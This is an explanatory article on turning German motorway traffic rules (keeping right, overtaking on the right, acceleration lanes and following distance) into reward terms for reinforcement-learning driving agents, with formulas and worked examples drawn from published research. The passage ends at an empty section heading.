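# Traffic rules as rewards for reinforcement-learning driving agents

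## What the agent learns from, and which traffic rules are at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and a designer writes the formula for it. Researchers have trained simulated cars this way to keep a lane, cross junctions and join motorways. A car on a public road also has to obey traffic law, but reinforcement learning has no built-in traffic rules. An agent learns to obey a rule only if doing so raises its reward, either because the designer has written the rule into the formula or because breaking the rule tends to lead to something else that lowers the reward, such as a crash.

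### A motorway scene

In *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018) trained agents for situations such as a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane German motorway closing on a slower lorry. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

The agent controls one vehicle, called the ego vehicle. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the scene in numbers. Here the state includes the ego vehicle's speed and lane, and the difference between its speed and the desired speed. It also covers up to two lanes on either side, giving the distance and relative speed of the two nearest vehicles ahead and the nearest one behind in each lane. For every lane, it gives the type (normal or acceleration lane) and the distance to the end of the lane. The agent then picks one of five actions: accelerate, decelerate,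 change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or carry on as before. It cannot abort a lane change. The simulator advances the traffic and returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and training improves this policy.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

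The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward seven steps ahead counts for just under half as much as an immediate one, and a reward twenty steps ahead for about an eighth. The discount factor affects whether the agent learns to overtake, because overtaking reduces the reward at first and increases it later. Suppose that staying behind the lorry earns a reward of 0.2 per step, while pulling out earns nothing for three steps and 0.4 per step after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 2.0 for staying and about 2.9 for pulling out, so the agent learns to overtake. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are 0.4 and 0.1, so it learns to stay behind.

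To choose among the five actions, the agent needs to estimate the return from each. One way to do this is Q-learning, which gives every pair of state s and action a a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot hold every state. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to try manoeuvres that currently have low values, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. In an example from Wolf and colleagues, the trained agent is driving behind a slower vehicle and "change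 lane to the left" has the highest Q-value. The agent pulls out, accelerates past the vehicle and returns to the right-most lane.

All of this happens in simulation. Three simulators recur in the research:

- SUMO simulates traffic on roads whose layout, density and driver behaviour the researcher can set, and Wolf and colleagues trained their agents in it.
- highway-env is a deliberately minimal simulator for tactical decisions. Its standard motorway has four lanes and fifty other vehicles, and the agent makes one decision per second.
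- CARLA renders towns and motorways in three dimensions and supplies simulated cameras and lidar (laser range-finding).

### Four German motorway rules

Wolf and colleagues took four rules from German traffic law and gave each its own reward term, that is, its own component of the number the agent receives. In plain words, and leaving the legal text and its exceptions aside, they are these:

- Keep right. Drive in the right-most lane and use the others to overtake slower vehicles.
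- Do not overtake on the right.
- Keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front.
- Treat the acceleration lane as a special case. A car joining the motorway may pass traffic on its left and does not have to be in the right-most lane. A car already on the motorway may not move into the acceleration lane.

Unlike the other three rules, the minimum distance would make sense on any road in the world, because a car that follows too closely will hit the one in front when that one brakes. Keeping right is a convention, and keeping left works just as well in countries that drive on the left. A designer therefore has to specify a convention like keeping right more explicitly than the minimum distance.

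### The case for leaving the rules out

The designers of highway-env would leave a good deal unsaid. In Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, they decline to specify every aspect of good driving and propose a reward "as simple and straightforward as possible". For most of their driving tasks it has two parts:

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

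The first term rewards speed v, scaled between the lowest and highest speeds. The second is a penalty that applies only when the ego vehicle crashes, and a and b are weights. Neither term includes the gap to the vehicle ahead. The designers expect the agent to learn to keep a safe gap anyway, since the vehicle ahead could brake at any time and an agent that follows too closely will incur crash penalties.

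Keeping the reward to a few terms has advantages, because each extra term needs a weight that could be set wrong. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) went further and proposed letting road rules emerge instead of hard-coding them. They placed many learning agents on the same roads and rewarded them for reaching a destination quickly without a crash, with a small penalty for jerky control. The agents learned to drive in lanes and use traffic lights.

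A collision penalty can teach the agent to keep some gap, but the size of that gap depends on the rewards and penalties. Suppose that closing up on the car ahead earns slightly more speed reward per step and raises the chance of a crash in that step by a small amount p. Closing up raises the agent's expected total reward whenever the extra speed reward exceeds p times the loss from a crash, which is the collision penalty plus everything the agent would have earned by driving on. The agent therefore learns to stop closing up where the extra speed no longer makes up for the added risk, and that gap need not match the one the law requires. The value of p also depends on the simulated traffic. If the cars in front never brake hard, an agent can tailgate for millions of steps without crashing.

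*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) records a training run that shows this trade-off. Its version of the highway-env motorway subtracts 1 for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for being in the right-most lane. Over the first million steps the agent learned to slow down and stay right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it had reached 0.85. After that the agent learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the extra crashes removed. A designer who wanted a cautious driver would therefore have had to change the reward values.

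Pal and colleagues measured the gap directly. At junctions modelled on real ones, their agents kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, against 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic, so the agents committed about three and a half times as many violations. Their definition of a safe distance is also weak. It requires only that the following car could slow to the speed of the car in front before touching it, assuming the car in front holds its speed. Two cars travelling nose to tail at exactly 120 km/h meet this definition, because their relative speed is zero and so the required distance is zero. The definition does not account for hard braking by the car in front, the event on which highway-env's designers base their argument.

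### Conventions

If the simulated cars around it do not react to its choice of lane, an agent gains nothing by moving back to the right after overtaking, and it loses time if it soon meets another slow vehicle. The keep-right rule benefits faster drivers coming up behind, but the agent's reward does not include the time they lose when it stays in their way.

The agent could learn the rule unaided only if breaking it caused the agent trouble with other traffic. Pal and colleagues' results on traffic lights are consistent with this. A single agent at a junction had no need to follow the signals, while agents trained in denser traffic or with less reliable sensors ran them less often. Even then, the agents agreed only on a signal, not on its meaning. They received the lights as bare numbers, so the researchers had to watch each trained policy to work out which number it treated as red.

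Something similar happened in their motorway experiment. The agents had different top speeds and sorted themselves into a fast lane and a slow lane, which is the purpose of a keep-right rule, but the fast cars ended up on the right. This is as good for traffic flow as the German arrangement, but it would be illegal and dangerous on a German motorway. Each agent also had to fix its path at the start, so the agents could not have learned to pull out to overtake and then move back, which is most of what keeping right requires of a driver.

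A simple reward is even worse at teaching an agent not to overtake on the right, because this ban removes an option that can earn reward. When the left lane is slow and the right lane is free, an agent rewarded for speed gains by passing on the right, and it loses reward only if the simulated drivers change lanes without looking. In dense traffic, it can also gain by using the short, empty acceleration lane to pass the queue. It loses reward if it stays in that lane too long, but not if it merges back in time.

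Researchers generally reward a convention explicitly when they want the agent to follow it, and highway-env's designers do so here despite their own principle. The standard motorway task, described in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, gives a reward of 0.1 for driving in the right-most lane, a quarter of the reward for full speed, and still gives none for keeping a gap. Farama Foundation's merging task also rewards the agent for making room for vehicles coming off the ramp. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), which uses the same simulator, writes the preference for the right lane as a separate formula.

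### Evidence from larger experiments

The experiments of 2020 were small, and more training might supply the missing rules. Self-play, in which every car on the simulated road runs a copy of the same learning policy, is the current test of that possibility. It can teach cars to avoid crashes very well. Gigaflow, a large self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

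Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, asked which traffic rules a driving policy picks up as it learns to drive safely. They trained a policy on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, the city where they hope to deploy it. The reward covered collisions, red lights, lane-keeping and progress, but not giving way at junctions or to pedestrians. They then built test scenes and observed how the policy behaved in them.

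Turning from the correct lane emerged. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane, it turned from that lane only once. Some of this may be due to the route rather than to learning from traffic, because the waypoints the agents had to reach followed a map of legal lane connections. The agents did not learn to give way according to the rules. In 63 scenes, a car behind a yield line on a side road met a car on the main road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, and hiding the yield lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one. At crosswalks, the agents stopped for waiting pedestrians 39% of the time.

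The yielding result is the most informative because the cars drove safely without obeying the law. Two copies of one policy can settle who goes first using any cue they have both learned. A human driver on the main road doesn't know that cue and won't expect to have to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) argues more generally that self-play policies drift from human behaviour and may fail to coordinate safely with people.

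More training does not obviously close that distance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) followed self-play policies through 100 billion steps and tested them both among other self-play cars and among cars that follow a standard car-following model. It concludes that "scaling RL alone is not enough". Adding terms to the reward may not help either. The policies' results differed more between the two kinds of traffic under a complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane alignment, than under a simple one. However, those terms concern driving style, not the conventions that other drivers rely on. Sisask and colleagues recommend larger models and longer training, along with explicitly aligning the policy with the traffic code.

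### How systems handle rules at present

Most reinforcement-learning driving agents do not handle traffic rules explicitly. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 100 papers that use CARLA and concluded that most systems optimise for task success and have no explicit rule-checking layer, so nobody can be sure their manoeuvres are legal. They cite only three papers for this conclusion, but their inventory of reward terms supports it, listing some seventy papers with a collision penalty and seven with a penalty for infractions such as running a red light. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found much the same beyond CARLA. The rule terms it found mostly covered basic rules on lane keeping, speeding and following distance, and the literature lacked a mechanism for obeying several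 laws at once or relaxing one when the situation calls for it.

A designer can state a traffic rule in three ways. A penalty is a negative reward term for breaking the rule, but the agent may still break it if doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A constraint is a limit that the learning algorithm must keep to while it maximises reward, such as a limit on the share of driving time spent too close to the car in front. An action filter is a check outside the learned policy that blocks an unsafe or unlawful action before the car carries it out.

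All three need a test for whether the ego vehicle is breaking the rule, based on the available data. Such a test can be hard to write. Sisask and colleagues want to reward yielding at stop lines but report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded.

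## Writing the lane rules as reward terms: keeping right, overtaking on the right, acceleration lanes

The German lane rules are in the federal road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), which are the German version of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. To penalise a breach, a designer has to work out when a rule applies, what it requires and what excuses a driver from it.

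Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, took the German rules for dual carriageways apart in this way. They wrote down the situation in which a rule applies, added each exception with a "not" in front of it, and put the required behaviour last. A rule in that form converts directly into a reward term:

r = −w if the rule applies, no exception holds and the ego vehicle does not do what the rule requires; otherwise r = 0

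The law does not supply the weight w, so the designer has to choose it.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on court decisions and a legal commentary as well as the StVO, because courts have set numerical values for some phrases that the StVO leaves open. They restated each rule in ordinary language before writing a formula, so that a lawyer could check it. Both groups wrote their formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

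### Keeping right

Under § 2(2) of the StVO, drivers must keep as far to the right as possible. The German parliament, the Bundestag, confirmed in its answer to a petition that this includes motorways with several lanes. It is easy to test whether the ego vehicle is in the right-most lane. The exceptions are harder:

- A driver may pull out to overtake, but must move back to the right as soon as possible (§ 5(4)).
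- A driver may leave the right lane if the traffic is dense enough to justify it (§ 7(1)).
- Where a road outside built-up areas has three lanes in one direction, a driver may stay in the middle lane wherever a vehicle is standing or moving in the right lane, even if only now and then (§ 7(3c)). With more than three lanes, this applies to the second lane from the right.

Esterle and colleagues analysed the keep-right rule but left its formula to later work. They noted that nobody has set a value for traffic density that an automated vehicle could use. Maierhofer and colleagues also give no general keep-right formula. Wolf and colleagues include a keep-right term but do not give its exact condition or size.

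#### A bonus for the lane

The designers of highway-env sidestep the exceptions by giving the agent a bonus for the lane it is in. In the simulator's source code, which Farama Foundation publishes, lane numbers start at 0 on the left, and the bonus at each step is

0.1 × lane number / (number of lanes − 1)

On the standard four-lane road, the bonus is 0, 0.033, 0.067 and 0.1 for the lanes from left to right. The code uses the car's target lane, so the bonus changes as soon as the agent orders a lane change.

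How much the bonus matters depends on the reward for speed. In Farama Foundation's current default settings, the speed reward rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s. Each extra metre per second is therefore worth 0.04, and the full lane bonus is worth

0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5 m/s

or 9 km/h. Moving over by one lane is worth a third of that, 3 km/h. The code afterwards rescales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, but this shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the exchange rate stays the same.

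On an empty road, even a small bonus is enough to keep the agent in the right lane, because it loses no speed by moving there. In traffic, the agent can still gain reward by overtaking illegally. Suppose it is behind a lorry and could drive 5 km/h faster in the next lane. If the bonus is equivalent to 3 km/h of speed, the agent gains reward by pulling out. But § 5(2) allows a driver to overtake only when travelling substantially faster than the other vehicle, and Esterle and colleagues cite a court ruling that set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h.

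The mismatch is worse in slow traffic. Below 20 m/s the speed reward is zero, which leaves only the lane bonus. An agent that can choose between driving at 19 m/s in the left lane and 5 m/s in the right lane therefore earns more per step in the right lane. Yet § 7(1) releases drivers from the duty to keep right when traffic is dense.

The agent also collects the bonus for every second it spends further right, and the default settings include no penalty for changing lanes. It can therefore increase its reward by moving into a short gap between two lorries and immediately moving out again. On a three-lane road, human drivers don't have to weave like this under § 7(3c).

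#### A duty to move back

A reward closer to the law would penalise the agent only for staying out of the right lane without an excuse. At each step, the simulator could check whether

- there is a lane to the right of the ego vehicle, not counting an acceleration lane;
- the ego vehicle could move into that lane with a safe gap in front and behind;
- the lane would stay free for at least T seconds.

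The penalty applies if all three are true. For the last check, let d be the distance to the next vehicle ahead in the right-hand lane and v_front its speed. The ego vehicle would catch up with it after

t_free = d / (v_ego − v_front)

seconds, or never if the vehicle ahead is at least as fast.

Suppose that T is 20 seconds, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the lorries in the right lane drive at 22 m/s. The right lane then counts as free if the next lorry is at least 160 m ahead. The agent may stay in the middle lane if there is a lorry every 150 m, which is roughly the situation § 7(3c) describes, but it has to move back to the right after each lorry if they are a kilometre apart.

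The StVO does not specify T, and no single value would suit every lane. On a three-lane road the exception covers only the middle lane, so an agent in the left lane needs a much smaller T. A two-lane carriageway has no exception. The designer also needs a separate test for dense traffic, to switch the penalty off where § 7(1) applies.

The agent must observe whatever the penalty depends on, or the penalty will seem random. Wolf and colleagues' state would be sufficient here because it covers the neighbouring lanes. A designer could also make keeping right a constraint instead of penalizing violations.

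### Overtaking on the right

§ 5(1) requires drivers to overtake on the left, as does Article 11 of the Vienna Convention. Esterle and colleagues point out that neither text defines overtaking. A designer can choose among three definitions, each of which penalises different behaviour:

- **The whole manoeuvre.** The ego vehicle changes lane, passes the other vehicle and returns to its original lane. Esterle and colleagues attribute this definition to earlier work by Rizaldi and colleagues.
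- **A completed pass.** The ego vehicle is first behind the other vehicle, then to the right of it, then in front. Esterle and colleagues use this definition because German courts already count passing as overtaking. They cite a decision of the Federal Court of Justice from 1968.
- **A higher speed.** The ego vehicle is to the right of another vehicle and drives faster than it does. Maierhofer and colleagues use this definition, and Wolf and colleagues count violations in a similar way.

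Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane at 100 km/h and draws level with a car doing 95 km/h in the left lane. If the ego vehicle then slows down and drops back, it has broken the rule only under the higher-speed definition. If it continues until it is in front, it has also completed a pass. It has carried out the whole manoeuvre only if it started in the left lane, moved right to get by and then returned to the left lane.

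The strict, higher-speed definition has support in the law. § 7 lists situations in which drivers may go faster on the right than on the left, and this list would be unnecessary if they were always allowed to. Esterle and colleagues draw the same inference from the ban on passing.

#### What the definition does to the reward

The higher-speed test needs only the current positions and speeds, so the simulator can apply it at every step. The agent receives the penalty while it is still alongside the other vehicle, when slowing down can still help. A test for a completed pass needs a record of which vehicle was behind which, and the agent receives the penalty only after the pass is over.

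The strict test also records violations when the agent has done very little. If a car in the left lane slows from 110 to 95 km/h, an ego vehicle driving beside it at a steady 105 km/h starts to break the rule. Wolf and colleagues suspect that this is why their highway agent's violations levelled off at about 2% of driving time during training. The agent almost never completed an overtake on the right, but it sometimes drove faster than a vehicle to its left, which their measure counted as a violation.

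If the agent receives a fixed penalty for each step it spends alongside the car it is passing, a faster, more dangerous pass incurs a smaller total penalty. Two cars, each 5 m long, are side by side while one moves 10 m relative to the other. With one step per second, passing at a speed difference of 2 m/s takes five steps and incurs five penalties, while passing at a difference of 10 m/s takes one step and incurs one. At a difference of 15 m/s, the cars are side by side for only two-thirds of a second, so a check that runs once per second can miss the pass.

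Making the penalty proportional to the speed difference Δv removes this incentive. If the agent loses c · Δv · Δt in each step of length Δt, the total over a pass is

c × (length of ego vehicle + length of other vehicle)

at any speed, provided that the steps are short enough. A penalty proportional to the square of Δv would make faster passes cost more.

#### Queues and slow traffic

The StVO has two exceptions for heavy traffic. When traffic is so dense that queues have formed in the lanes, § 7(2) lets drivers go faster on the right than on the left. When a queue in the left lane is stationary or moving slowly, § 7(2a) lets drivers overtake it on the right with extreme caution and at a slightly higher speed.

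Maierhofer and colleagues put numbers on these exceptions in a rule they label R_I2. The ego vehicle must not drive faster than a vehicle to its left unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The vehicle to the left is in a queue, in slow-moving traffic or in congestion, and the ego vehicle is less than 20 km/h faster.
- A broad lane marking separates the two vehicles, as it does where lanes branch off towards another road.
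- The ego vehicle is on an access ramp and the other vehicle is on the main carriageway, but not in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion.

"To its left" here means alongside, with the two vehicles overlapping lengthwise. Maierhofer and colleagues define the three kinds of heavy traffic by counting the slow vehicles further ahead in the same lane:

| Traffic in the left lane | At least three vehicles ahead driving no faster than |
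|---|---|
| Queue | 60 km/h |
| Slow-moving traffic | 30 km/h |
| Congestion | 10 km/h |

The ego vehicle may therefore drive at 65 km/h beside a queue moving at 50 km/h, but not at 75 km/h. If the traffic on the left is moving at 70 km/h, the ego vehicle may not drive faster than that traffic, however dense it is.

With these values, only the 60 km/h limit affects the result, because three vehicles driving no faster than 10 km/h are also driving no faster than 60. Any vehicle in congestion or slow-moving traffic is therefore also in a queue. The definition ignores the speed of the vehicle being passed. A car approaching the end of a queue at 100 km/h counts as part of it if three slow vehicles are ahead, so the ego vehicle could pass that car on the right at 115 km/h without breaking the rule. An agent trained on this test could learn to do so. The designer could prevent this by also applying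 the 60 km/h limit to the vehicle being passed.

Esterle and colleagues formalise the same two paragraphs differently, and an agent would learn different behaviour from their version than from Maierhofer and colleagues'. They argue that § 7(2) and § 7(2a) mean essentially the same thing if overtaking is taken to mean passing, and they replace both with a single test for dense traffic, which is met when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 m of the ego vehicle. On a three-lane road, that is nine vehicles, counting the ego vehicle, in a stretch about 40 m long, or one for every 13 m of lane. Traffic moving at 50 km/h would normally be more spread out, so the ego vehicle could pass it at 65 km/h under Maierhofer and colleagues' rule but not under Esterle and colleagues'. In a tight jam, Esterle and colleagues set no limit on how much faster than the other vehicles the ego vehicle may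 go.

Maierhofer and colleagues applied the formula R_I2 to recordings of more than 2,500 human-driven vehicles, most filmed by drone on German motorways, and 99.17% of the vehicles obeyed it. This suggests that the formula rarely flags ordinary driving as illegal. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, however, so the result does not show how often drivers break the rule over a whole journey.

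### Acceleration lanes

An acceleration lane runs beside the motorway for a few hundred metres and then ends. A car in it is as far to the right as it can be, and it has to move left. If the ordinary lane terms stayed switched on, the agent would earn a keep-right reward for staying in the acceleration lane and a penalty for passing the slower cars that it needs to merge with. Wolf and colleagues therefore change the duties according to the lane:

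| | Ego vehicle on the motorway | Ego vehicle in the acceleration lane |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping right | Required | Not required |
| Passing a vehicle on its right | Penalised | Allowed |
| Moving into the acceleration lane | Penalised | Does not arise |

§ 7a(2) of the StVO lets drivers in an acceleration lane go faster than the traffic on the through lanes. In a deceleration lane, which leads off the motorway, § 7a(3) forbids this unless the traffic on the through lanes is at a standstill or barely moving. A simulator that labels both types of lane as "ramp" cannot apply the right rule to each.

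Maierhofer and colleagues' formula is narrower than § 7a(2). Beside free-flowing traffic, a car on the access ramp may exceed the speed of the cars on its left by any amount. Beside a queue, this exception doesn't apply, so the car may be only slightly faster, as in any other lane. The StVO sets no such limit for acceleration lanes, but a designer might want one, because a fast car is dangerous next to a line of slow ones that may pull out.

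The ban on entering the acceleration lane from the motorway is less explicit in the law. None of the paragraphs on overtaking, lane use and motorways (§§ 5, 7, 7a and 18) expressly forbids it. Without this ban in the reward, though, an agent could use the acceleration lane to pass a queue on the right without penalty.

To apply the ban on moving from the motorway into the acceleration lane, the simulator has to compare the ego vehicle's lane before and after each action. The current lane alone doesn't show whether the car came from the ramp or the motorway. The keep-right term also has to exclude the acceleration lane. If the designer numbers the lanes across the whole width of the road, the acceleration lane becomes the right-most lane, and a bonus like highway-env's would reward every car on the motorway for moving into it.

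The agent's state must also include enough information to determine which rules apply at any moment, and Wolf and colleagues provide this by including lane types. One of their agents, trained on both an ordinary motorway and a merging section, learned to overtake on the right only in the acceleration lane.

Wolf and colleagues have no reward term for § 18(3), which gives traffic on the main carriageway right of way at a ramp. Their merging agent has to learn to give way from the collision penalty and the minimum-distance rule. Esterle and colleagues add that § 18(3) may conflict with § 7(4), which requires drivers to let vehicles from an ending lane merge in turn. The StVO does not specify whether this requirement overrides the right of way.

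Keeping right can also be wrong for a car that is already on the motorway. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule R_I5 forbids the ego vehicle to move into the right-most lane if a vehicle ahead is about to enter that lane from the ramp. Their formula counts a vehicle as "about to enter" if it does so later in the recording. A reward has to be calculated before that is known, so a designer would need a substitute, such as whether any vehicle is in the acceleration lane within a certain distance ahead. The same check should switch off the keep-right penalty, or the agent will be penalized whichever lane it chooses.

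### Vague legal terms

The phrases "as soon as possible", "slightly higher speed" and "if traffic density justifies it" have no exact values. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that the law is imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. But a reward function must return a number at every step, even in doubtful cases.

Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe one way of dealing with this in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022). Together with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they identified more than 160 StVO rules that matter for motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

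Each of the 111 rules has two versions. One detects only cases where the driver certainly obeyed the rule, and the other only cases where the driver certainly broke it. Cases that neither version detects remain undecided.

Their worked example is the distance rule in § 4(1), under which a driver must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but the law does not list them. Vehicles driving in a convoy are one exception, and cars moving off after waiting in traffic may be another. The two versions treat the word differently:

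- To detect a certain violation, the test covers only clear cases: the vehicles are not in a convoy, and the speed is above 10 m/s. A driver who is too close under those conditions has broken the rule.
- To detect certain compliance, the test assumes that the rule applies to everyone outside a convoy, at any speed. A driver who keeps enough distance even then has obeyed it.

A car that moves off at 5 m/s close behind another is in neither group. Its driver has not kept the full distance, but might have a valid excuse.

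Only 62% of the 111 formalised rules were complete. The rest depended on terms that the project could define only in part or not at all. Fewer than 60 of its more than 600 terms had this problem, about half because they were vague legal concepts. The project tested only 26 of the rules in simulation, creating traffic scenes to check that its software detected both obedience and violation.

The DLR team built these tests to judge driving, but a designer could use the same idea in a reward. For the phrase "slightly higher speed" in the rule on passing a queue on the right, the designer might treat a speed difference of up to 10 km/h as certainly legal, one of more than 20 km/h as certainly illegal, and anything in between as undecided. These limits are illustrative.

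The designer then has to decide how to reward driving in the undecided range. If the agent is penalized only for certain violations and also earns reward for speed, it will learn to pass at just under 20 km/h. If it is penalized for everything that is not certainly legal, it will stay below 10 km/h, even where the law may allow more. The cautious choice fits the project's priority that a legal expert should agree whenever the system classifies its driving as lawful. Evaluating the trained agent with both versions gives a lower and an upper limit for how often it broke the rule.

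### One scene, scored step by step

The following scene compares a lane bonus with penalties for breaking the three rules. All the numbers are illustrative, and each step lasts one second. The lane bonus is 0.1 in the right lane, 0.05 in the middle lane and 0 in the left lane. The penalties are:

- 0.1 per step for staying out of the right lane when it will be free for at least 20 seconds and has a gap of at least 40 m behind the ego vehicle;
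- 0.5 per step for driving faster than a vehicle alongside on the left, with Maierhofer and colleagues' exception for queues;
- 1.0 for each move from the motorway into an acceleration lane.

The ego vehicle starts in the right lane of a three-lane motorway at 30 m/s, 100 m behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s. The table leaves out steps 31 to 60, during which the traffic becomes dense and slows.

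| Steps | What happens | Lane bonus | Rule penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The ego vehicle closes on the lorry in the right lane. | +0.50 | 0 |
| 6–20 | It moves to the middle lane, passes the lorry and gets 40 m ahead of it. | +0.75 | 0 |
| 21–24 | It stays in the middle lane, although the next lorry on the right is about 400 m ahead. | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 25–26 | Still in the middle lane, it passes a car in the left lane that is doing 25 m/s. | +0.10 | −1.20 |
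| 27–30 | It drives in the right lane. | +0.40 | 0 |
| 61–70 | In the right lane at 13 m/s, it passes a queue moving at 10 m/s in the middle lane. | +1.00 | 0 |
| 71–73 | It moves into an acceleration lane to get past more of the queue. | +0.30 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | **+3.25** | **−2.60** |

At step 6 the right lane does not count as free, because the ego vehicle would catch up with the lorry in 60 / 8 = 7.5 seconds. At step 21 it would take about 50 seconds to reach the next lorry, so the agent should move back. In steps 25 and 26 it breaks both the keep-right rule and the rule against overtaking on the right, and loses 0.6 per step. Moving to the right lane earlier would have avoided only the keep-right penalty, since the agent would still have been driving faster than a car to its left. To avoid the overtaking penalty as well, it would have had to slow to 25 m/s or move into the left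 lane behind the slower car.

The ego vehicle is moving 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) faster than the queue beside it. Maierhofer and colleagues allow a difference of up to 20 km/h, so there is no penalty.

Compared with driving in the right lane throughout, the agent loses 0.75 in lane bonus while overtaking legally in steps 6 to 20, but only 0.30 while staying in the middle lane illegally in steps 21 to 26. It then receives the full bonus in the acceleration lane, because that is now the lane furthest to the right.

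## Writing the following-distance rule as a reward term

Section 4(1) of the StVO generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it gives no distance for cars. BGN, a German statutory accident insurer, calls the paragraph rather unspecific. The designer therefore has to choose a distance or a formula, and this choice largely determines how closely the trained agent will follow other cars.

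### Fixed distances and time headways

The StVO gives numbers for some other vehicles. Under § 4(3), lorries over 3.5 tonnes and buses must keep at least 50 m from the vehicle ahead when they drive faster than 50 km/h on a motorway. Under § 2(3a), vehicles that may drive on ice or snow without winter tyres, such as motorcycles, must keep a gap in metres of at least half their speed in km/h. German drivers know the same formula as a general rule of thumb, "half the speedometer". For a car at 108 km/h (30 m/s), it gives 54 m.

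The schedule of fines, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), also compares the gap with the speedometer reading:

| Speed | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Standard fine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 km/h | Too short | €25 |
| Over 80 km/h | Too short, but at least a quarter of the speedometer reading | €35 |
| Over 80 km/h | Less than a quarter of the reading | Higher, in steps that depend on the gap and the speed |

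For the worst cases above 100 km/h, the driver normally also receives a driving ban.

Both fractions correspond to a fixed time headway, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. A speed of v metres per second is 3.6v km/h, so half the speedometer reading, taken in metres, is a gap of 1.8v metres, or a headway of 1.8 seconds. A quarter of the reading gives a headway of 0.9 seconds. A designer could use 1.8 seconds as the target and treat anything below 0.9 seconds as a serious violation.

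*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) penalises its agent for a headway below 1.3 seconds, which is 39 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The German rule of thumb is to keep a distance in metres of at least half the speed in km/h, or 54 m at this speed. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty while following up to 15 m closer than the rule allows.

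A headway is easy to compute, but it leaves out the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 54 m behind a lorry, has the same headway whether the lorry is travelling at 30 m/s or 22 m/s, but if the lorry is travelling at 22 m/s, the car will reach it in under seven seconds if neither changes speed.

### The braking-based safe distance

The wording of § 4(1) suggests a different calculation, based on what happens when the vehicle ahead brakes.

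Suppose that vehicle is travelling at speed v_f and brakes with deceleration b_f. It comes to rest after v_f² / (2b_f) metres. The ego vehicle, at speed v, carries on unchanged during the reaction time t_r and covers v · t_r metres. It then brakes with deceleration b and covers another v² / (2b) metres. To stop without a crash, it can use the original gap plus the distance that the vehicle ahead travels while braking. The smallest sufficient gap is therefore

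d_safe = v · t_r + v² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f)

With both vehicles at 30 m/s, a reaction time of 1 second, and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, this gives

30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m

The result is close to the 54 m from half the speedometer, but the two tests diverge when the speeds differ:

| Test, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s | Vehicle ahead at 30 m/s | Vehicle ahead at 22 m/s |
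|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer | 54 m | 54 m |
| Headway of 1.3 s | 39 m | 39 m |
| Quarter of the speedometer | 27 m | 27 m |
| Braking-based safe distance | 48.75 m | 74.75 m |

The half-speedometer rule and the braking-based distance also scale differently with speed, because braking distances grow with the square of speed. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the half-speedometer rule is stricter up to about 138 km/h, and the braking-based distance is stricter above that.

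*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses this formula to check driving actions that a language model proposes. It sets the reaction time to 0.4 seconds, which is plausible for a computer. In the example above, that change would cut the safe distance from 48.75 m to 30.75 m. With the original reaction time, but with an ego vehicle that could brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 6, the distance would rise to 63.75 m. The designer's assumptions about braking and reaction time can therefore matter more than the choice between this formula and a fixed headway.

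#### Where the formula fails

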